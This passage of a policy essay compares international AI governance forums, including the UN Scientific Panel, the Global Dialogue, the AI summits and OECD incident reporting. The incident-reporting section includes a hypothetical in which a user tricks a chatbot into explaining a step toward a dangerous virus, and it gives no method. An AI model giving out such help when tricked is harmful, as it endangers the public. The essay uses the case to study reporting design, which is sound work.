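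People outside government had mixed feelings about the meeting. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies, investors, academics and human rights groups, noted in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that participants discussed concerns civil society had raised for years, such as the power of a few technology companies. But its *Civil Society Read Out Report* said that women and Indigenous Peoples had too small a part in the meeting, that discussion of human rights was uneven across themes, and that participants from outside government had few chances to talk directly with governments. A meeting of thousands can therefore repeat Bletchley's problem in a different form, because people can attend and still have no say.

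### Is the Panel independent?

Ukraine's complaint about a conflict of interest was the most specific. Britain's delegate raised a wider issue, urging the Panel's members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. The EU wanted the Panel to work free of outside pressure.

The Panel has some protection from outside influence. Its members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. The donors were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, with no AI company among them. UN staff helped with drafting but answered to the members on content.

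These safeguards have gaps. The Assembly made candidates disclose their interests but did not require the UN to publish the disclosures. The report describes a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full, but does not record who disagreed or how the group settled disputes. Ressa called the findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", explaining that the most contested claims needed the most evidence and negotiation. If she is right, the need for agreement made the report more cautious.

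The UN also has an interest in the panel's conclusions. The members started from the premise that the UN is the foremost global forum for cross-border risks of this scale, and they described a UN platform for talks with AI developers as a promising option. Both views are defensible, but a government that shares the American objection will notice that they come from a UN panel and favor a larger role for the UN.

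Bengio's two positions raise a different problem. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, which the Panel cites repeatedly, even for its account of the "evidence dilemma". Governments that read both documents may think they have two separate assessments when some of the evidence and reasoning is the same.

### Can either body change anything?

At the launch, a reporter from Agence France-Presse compared the Panel to the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). She argued that the IPCC had spent decades describing climate change without getting governments to act, and wondered whether a panel with no power to make recommendations could do better. Another reporter asked why the Panel's members had not proposed an international body to test new models before release.

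Bengio replied that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts. He argued that if the Panel recommended policies, governments would fight over its science as they had over IPCC summaries. Scientists could still campaign in their own names, as he and Ressa do. Ressa added that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva".

But governments in Geneva did not prescribe anything. The Assembly had designed the first Dialogue for discussion, ending with a summary, so the Panel left decisions to a forum with no mandate to make them. That weakens Bengio's defence, because separating science from policy works only if someone makes the policy.

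The members are barred from making recommendations, but they came close to doing so on both agendas. They described a shift "from content moderation to system architecture" as the most urgent change in governance. They meant that governments should regulate how companies design systems to target and persuade people, rather than act against individual false posts. They also wrote that action is needed on AI agents, including better rules on liability and incident reporting.

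Supporters of the Dialogue had modest aims for it. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, called it a "dialogue of dialogues", and officials said it would complement existing forums without centralising governance, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. This limited role addresses the American fear of a world regulator, but it also leaves important decisions to be made elsewhere. That summer, the G7 brought the heads of frontier AI companies to its leaders' meeting at Évian in France, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports.

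For many governments, the most immediate problem is dependence on foreign AI. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a difficult choice between American systems, which their owners control, and Chinese models, which anyone can download. Bengio said that states asked many questions about this dependence and about concentrated power when he and Ressa met the General Assembly in June. Wider access could help these states both audit a welfare system and test a frontier model, but it would not oblige anyone to do either.

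### Preparing for New York

The second Dialogue will take place in May 2027 alongside a UN forum on science and technology for the Sustainable Development Goals, a setting that again favours development. The Panel will present its first comprehensive report there. Before then, its members plan to consult more outside experts and take account of what governments said in Geneva.

They also plan shorter briefs on urgent subjects, such as the environment, child safety and how well existing rules work, and possibly AI in space, quantum technology, courts and financial markets. The list is open-ended, but so far it does not include discrimination, work or loss of control, although a brief on courts might cover biased decisions.

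The new co-chairs must also get governments to agree on common priorities for the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact. Judging by the statements in Geneva, governments will find it easiest to agree on access. The Group of 77 already accepts safeguards against discrimination, and the EU wants faster warnings about frontier AI, so a text could include both. Whether it goes further will depend partly on the United States, which does not accept that the UN should run the process.

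## Should one forum handle both agendas, or should they be divided?

Governments already discuss AI at the summits, the UN, the OECD, the Council of Europe and elsewhere, and nobody expects them to move everything into one organisation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) says the result may be a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge. The practical question is therefore which tasks to combine. Supporters of a joint forum argue that the same measures reduce both kinds of harm, and that many countries will reject rules on frontier AI if their own concerns are missing. Supporters of separate forums argue that broad meetings produce vague texts, that small groups agree faster, and that the two agendas need different experts.

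### The same measures could serve both agendas

The Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction, has backed proposals from people who campaign on present harms. Its *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* takes two of its three proposals from the AI Now Institute, whose director criticised company power at Bletchley. The first would make developers of general-purpose models legally liable, so that they cannot use a disclaimer to leave smaller firms responsible for damage. The second would regulate a model throughout its development, including the choice of training data. The third, from the draft of the EU's AI Act, would require that a person be able to override an AI system's decisions.

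The Center reasons that a company that must pay for damage will check a model for bias and dangerous abilities before releasing it. It also thinks the two camps are more likely to get liability laws passed if they campaign together. But liability deters less when a disaster would cost more than the company owns. National legislatures pass liability laws, so the two camps could cooperate on them without sharing an international forum.

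Incident reporting is a better test of the argument, because governments would have to exchange the reports. Companies, users or victims tell an authority about harm that AI has caused or nearly caused, so that others can prevent a repeat. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes a form for the OECD with 29 questions, seven of them compulsory. It defines an incident as an event in which AI leads to harm, including breaches of human rights and labour law, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. Advisers from business, civil society and trade unions contributed.

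Two events can fit on the OECD form but need different treatment. Suppose a supermarket chain uses AI to sort job applications, and the software ranks women over 50 too low. In another case, a user tricks a chatbot into explaining a difficult step in making a dangerous virus, but the developer notices and alerts the police before the user can act.

| | Biased hiring | Near miss with a virus |
|---|---|---|
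| Severity on the OECD form | Incident | Hazard |
| Who knows what happened | Applicants know only their own results; the employer has the rest | A few of the developer's employees |
| Evidence needed | Results for many applicants, by age and sex | The conversation, the safeguard that failed, and tests of whether the trick works again |
| Who needs the report | Applicants, the equality regulator, courts | Security officials and developers of similar models |
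| What the public can safely know | The employer's name and the size of the gap | That a safeguard failed, but not how to repeat it |
| What should follow | Corrected software, compensation, perhaps a fine | A repaired safeguard and a warning to other developers |

The seven compulsory questions cover little more than what happened, how AI was involved, how severe the harm was and who is reporting it. The name of the organisation that used the software is optional, although a rejected applicant could do little without it. Another optional question asks for the steps to reproduce the incident, which would help engineers repair the chatbot but could also help another attacker. Muehlhauser suggests in *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy* that a regulator could keep many reports confidential, including those on close calls. Confidentiality suits the virus case, but it would leave the supermarket's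 other applicants unaware that they might have a claim.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines incident reporting in nine American industries. It finds that few systems both help an industry learn from mistakes and hold companies responsible for them, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. A rejected applicant needs a regulator that can impose fines, but an engineer who expects a fine will not volunteer a near miss. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need several systems, each with one goal. The American aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of employees, such as pilots and air traffic controllers.

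Both agendas involve some learning and some accountability. After a deadly AI-assisted attack, the public would want to hold someone responsible, and employers could learn from one another's experience with biased software. So a joint forum could usefully agree on definitions and a common reporting form, but separate authorities would probably have to handle the reports. Shared measures are therefore a better argument for common standards than for a common institution.

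### Rules on frontier AI need wide consent

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) makes a political case for combining the agendas. It starts from the premises that AI's risks cross borders, so no country can protect itself alone, and that countries at different levels of development have different priorities. It concludes that the UN should be at the centre of a single framework for safety and fair access to AI. Most of the contributors worked for Chinese companies, universities or institutes, and the conclusion is close to China's official position, although a Cambridge researcher co-led the work. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* similarly proposes one agreement on sharing AI's benefits, reducing its risks and making legitimate decisions about it.

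A joint forum also costs less to attend. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) point out that poorer states and civil society groups cannot afford to send people to every meeting. They also cite the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as an example of separate treaties working against each other. Under the protocol, governments encouraged industry to switch to gases that turned out to be a serious problem for the climate, and took decades to agree on a correction. AI safeguards that make a chatbot more biased could cause a similar conflict.

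Rules on frontier AI may not need every country's consent. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks international rules could focus on five to ten very large companies, because only they can afford the chips and data centres needed to train the most capable models. On this view, inspecting a data centre in Texas would not require Kenya's agreement. Belfield admits that his case would be much weaker if developers learned to train such models with less computing power.

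Even so, the international agency he proposes would promote other countries' access to AI as well as check safeguards, and under a linked agreement only countries that followed its rules could import the most advanced chips. This bargain joins the catastrophe agenda to the growth and access agenda, but it offers nothing to people suffering present harms, such as a family that loses its benefits because of faulty software. Statements at the first Global Dialogue suggest that many governments would accept such a bargain, since developing countries gave priority to access. The need for governments' consent is therefore a better reason to discuss access alongside frontier AI than to discuss present harms there.

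Universal membership also makes agreement harder. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes this as the central tension of the UN process, because every country takes part on formally equal terms and may agree only on the lowest common denominator. It notes that the protection of children stood out among the themes of the first Dialogue. This suggests that narrowing the subject could ease the problem without reducing membership. The Montreal Protocol combined many members with a narrow subject, and governments might agree sooner on how chatbots should treat children than on AI as a whole.

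### Would narrower or smaller meetings achieve more?

Velasco and colleagues argue that the summits should keep advanced AI as their main subject. They attribute part of the Montreal Protocol's success to its clearly defined scope, and warn that a wide agenda could draw the summits into other disputes, such as those over social media. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, go further and favour a separate treaty for AI safety.

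Experience with other treaties partly supports them. According to Cihon and colleagues, 19 countries took eight months in 1947 to agree on cutting tariffs by 26%. In the trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The later talks covered much more than tariffs, so the number of countries explains only part of the delay. Cihon and colleagues also describe how negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, though the country later left.

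The AI summits offer mixed evidence on whether broader forums produce vaguer texts. New Delhi had the most endorsers and a very vague text, but ministers at Seoul covered more subjects than Bletchley had and were still more precise about catastrophe. A narrower subject does not guarantee precision. The Council of Europe's AI treaty covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) point out in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that its drafters deliberately kept the principles general so that states could apply them flexibly.

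The case for small groups depends on who is in them. Belfield expected the United States and its allies to begin with their network of safety institutes and the summits, and gradually build an agency. He wrote this in September 2024, before the American government rejected global governance of AI and let its own institute weaken. A group with every important frontier developer would also have to include China, and could take years to agree even if it were small.

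These governments also have a conflict of interest, because they would have to restrain their own most valuable companies. Cihon and colleagues note that leading AI states have resisted international rules on landmines and cyberwarfare. A small group can move quickly when its members already want the same rules, but keeping the group small does not give them a reason to want rules.

### A two-track plan for the summits

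Velasco and colleagues tried to combine the advantages of both arrangements. They wrote their plan before the Paris summit but did not post it on a public research archive until January 2026. The group included Henry de Zoete, who had led Britain's approach to the Bletchley summit, Yoshua Bengio and two employees of Google DeepMind, though not every author endorsed every proposal.

| | Track 1 | Track 2 |
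|---|---|---|
| Subject | Governing advanced AI | Using advanced AI in the public interest, and its wider effects on society |
| Participants | States with strong AI industries or expertise, and leading AI companies as members or observers | A wider group of countries |
| Who sets the agenda | A committee of Track 1 members | The host |
| Declarations | The main political effort | Other results, not specified |

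Track 1 members would also choose each host two years ahead. Hosting would rotate between regions, and the members would vote on bids from members in the region whose turn it was. A small permanent staff would help successive hosts plan together, and the core group would hold a technical meeting between the yearly summits. These changes would make it harder for one host to drop a subject, as France largely did with loss of control.

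The plan offers less to countries outside the core. It lists 16 possible members of Track 1, including the European Union, but none from Africa or Latin America. Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, which all took part in the negotiations at Bletchley, would lose their place. Switzerland is not on the list either, so under the plan it could not have bid for the 2027 summit.

Neither track would guarantee a place for present harms. Both deal with advanced AI and so leave out older software. Track 2 could cover discrimination by new models, but only if the host chose to include it, and its participants would be further from the main declaration, like the speakers at the AI Fringe in London. To serve both agendas, Track 2 would need a permanent committee and its own commitments.

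Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that their focus on the most capable systems might create artificial divisions within AI governance, and that a select group could seem elitist. They respond that no other forum concentrates on these systems. This is still largely true of negotiations between governments, although the UN Scientific Panel now studies loss of control.

Governments have adopted little of the plan. They have named hosts for 2027 and 2028, which gives organisers more time, but Switzerland has still set its own priorities.

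### One scientific assessment or two?

The case for specialisation is strongest in science. A researcher who studies biased welfare decisions needs government records, legal knowledge and interviews with claimants. One who studies whether a model could help someone make a weapon needs laboratory expertise and test results that companies rarely publish.

*Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, October 2023) called for a specialist panel on AI safety. Its authors included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, so people with a stake in the industry were helping to design the body that would assess it.

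Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, proposed a fuller division after a workshop in July 2024. They thought no single process could be fast, rigorous and open to every country, so they recommended two reports:

1. **A broad UN report.** Scientists and governments would work on it together over several years and cover AI's benefits as well as many kinds of risk. The model was the UN's climate panel, where 195 governments approve the summary line by line. That process is slow, but governments are more likely to accept findings they have helped to write.
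2. **A specialist report on advanced AI.** Independent scientists would publish it at least once a year, with little government involvement, and could discuss uncertain future dangers.

The specialist report would need a permanent host, and Pouget and colleagues considered three. The network of AI safety institutes had good access to companies but few member countries. The OECD had experience, but its members were mainly rich countries and did not include China. The International Science Council was independent but had less reliable funding. Pouget and colleagues wanted the two teams to share advisers and agree in writing on how to use each other's work, but did not want either to wait for the other.

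The UN did not follow this design. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the Panel worked and a larger role in nominating experts, but richer countries refused. The Panel therefore reports every year without needing governments to approve its findings. Four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies.

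Two yearly reports by independent experts now focus on general-purpose AI, and Bengio leads or co-leads both. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a scientist-led UN report might weaken the treatment of risk without gaining the political support that comes from involving governments. So far the clearer loss has been in coverage of the evidence on bias, which Bengio's team left to broader assessments and the Panel then covered only briefly. A written agreement on who covers what might have prevented this, so the gap is stronger evidence of poor coordination than of a flaw in specialisation.

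The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) describes another way to divide the work, in which national governments would collect most of the data and the UN would combine their reports and ask for missing information, as the World Health Organization does with epidemic risks. This would cost the UN less and could cover the older software that both expert reports mostly leave out. But each government would have to report on its own police and welfare offices, and might be reluctant to examine them closely.

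### Does broad language let governments avoid duties?

A broad text can leave governments without firm duties on either agenda, which was part of DFRLab's complaint about the New Delhi declaration. Cihon and colleagues observe that governments sometimes satisfy their supporters by moving an issue to a forum with no power. Dividing the agendas would not prevent this, because a summit host could leave bias to the UN while UN diplomats left frontier AI to the summits.

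But governments can write a vague text without acting in bad faith. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that governments settled for a "vague" resolution on the Panel because they could not agree on detailed rules. They seem to have left those rules open and let the work go ahead, and the Panel still published its first findings within a year.

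The drafts would be the best evidence of why governments chose vague wording. If the same government removed both a duty to test models and a right to appeal against automated decisions, it was probably trying to avoid obligations. If poorer countries removed the duty because they had no one to do the tests, the vague wording would be an honest compromise. Published drafts seldom show who asked for a change, and the revised draft from New Delhi does not.

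Follow-up is easier to check than motive, because governments that sincerely postpone a decision can name a date, a responsible body and a budget. By that standard, the Paris Statement's omission of the risk thresholds planned at Seoul looks more like avoidance than a sincere effort to cover more issues, although a change of host and priorities may also explain it.

What governments do outside the summits also matters. A government that finds a summit too broad for firm duties can pass its own law, as the EU has done, or join a stricter agreement with fewer countries. But it cannot blame the summit's size for the lack of firm duties if it sends an issue to another forum and then tries to weaken the rules there. Amnesty accused Britain of roughly this over the Council of Europe's treaty.

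Cihon and colleagues proposed regular checks on whether AI forums contradict one another, cooperate, and fill gaps in coverage. Researchers would survey officials and compare the forums' texts, and the OECD or a UN coordinating board could review the results. These checks could show when every forum was leaving the same problem to another, though they would not reveal anyone's motives.

Governments may also have duties under human rights law that no declaration can remove. Druzin and colleagues criticize existing laws for addressing separate problems such as privacy and discrimination but not the risk of extinction. They argue that the right to life already obliges states to regulate that risk, even without scientific certainty about its size. Amnesty relies on the same body of law when it campaigns against biased policing and welfare software. Human rights law could therefore give both agendas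 a common legal basis, whichever forum discusses them. It would be easier to apply to discrimination, which many courts already know how to judge, than to extinction, whose likelihood nobody can measure.
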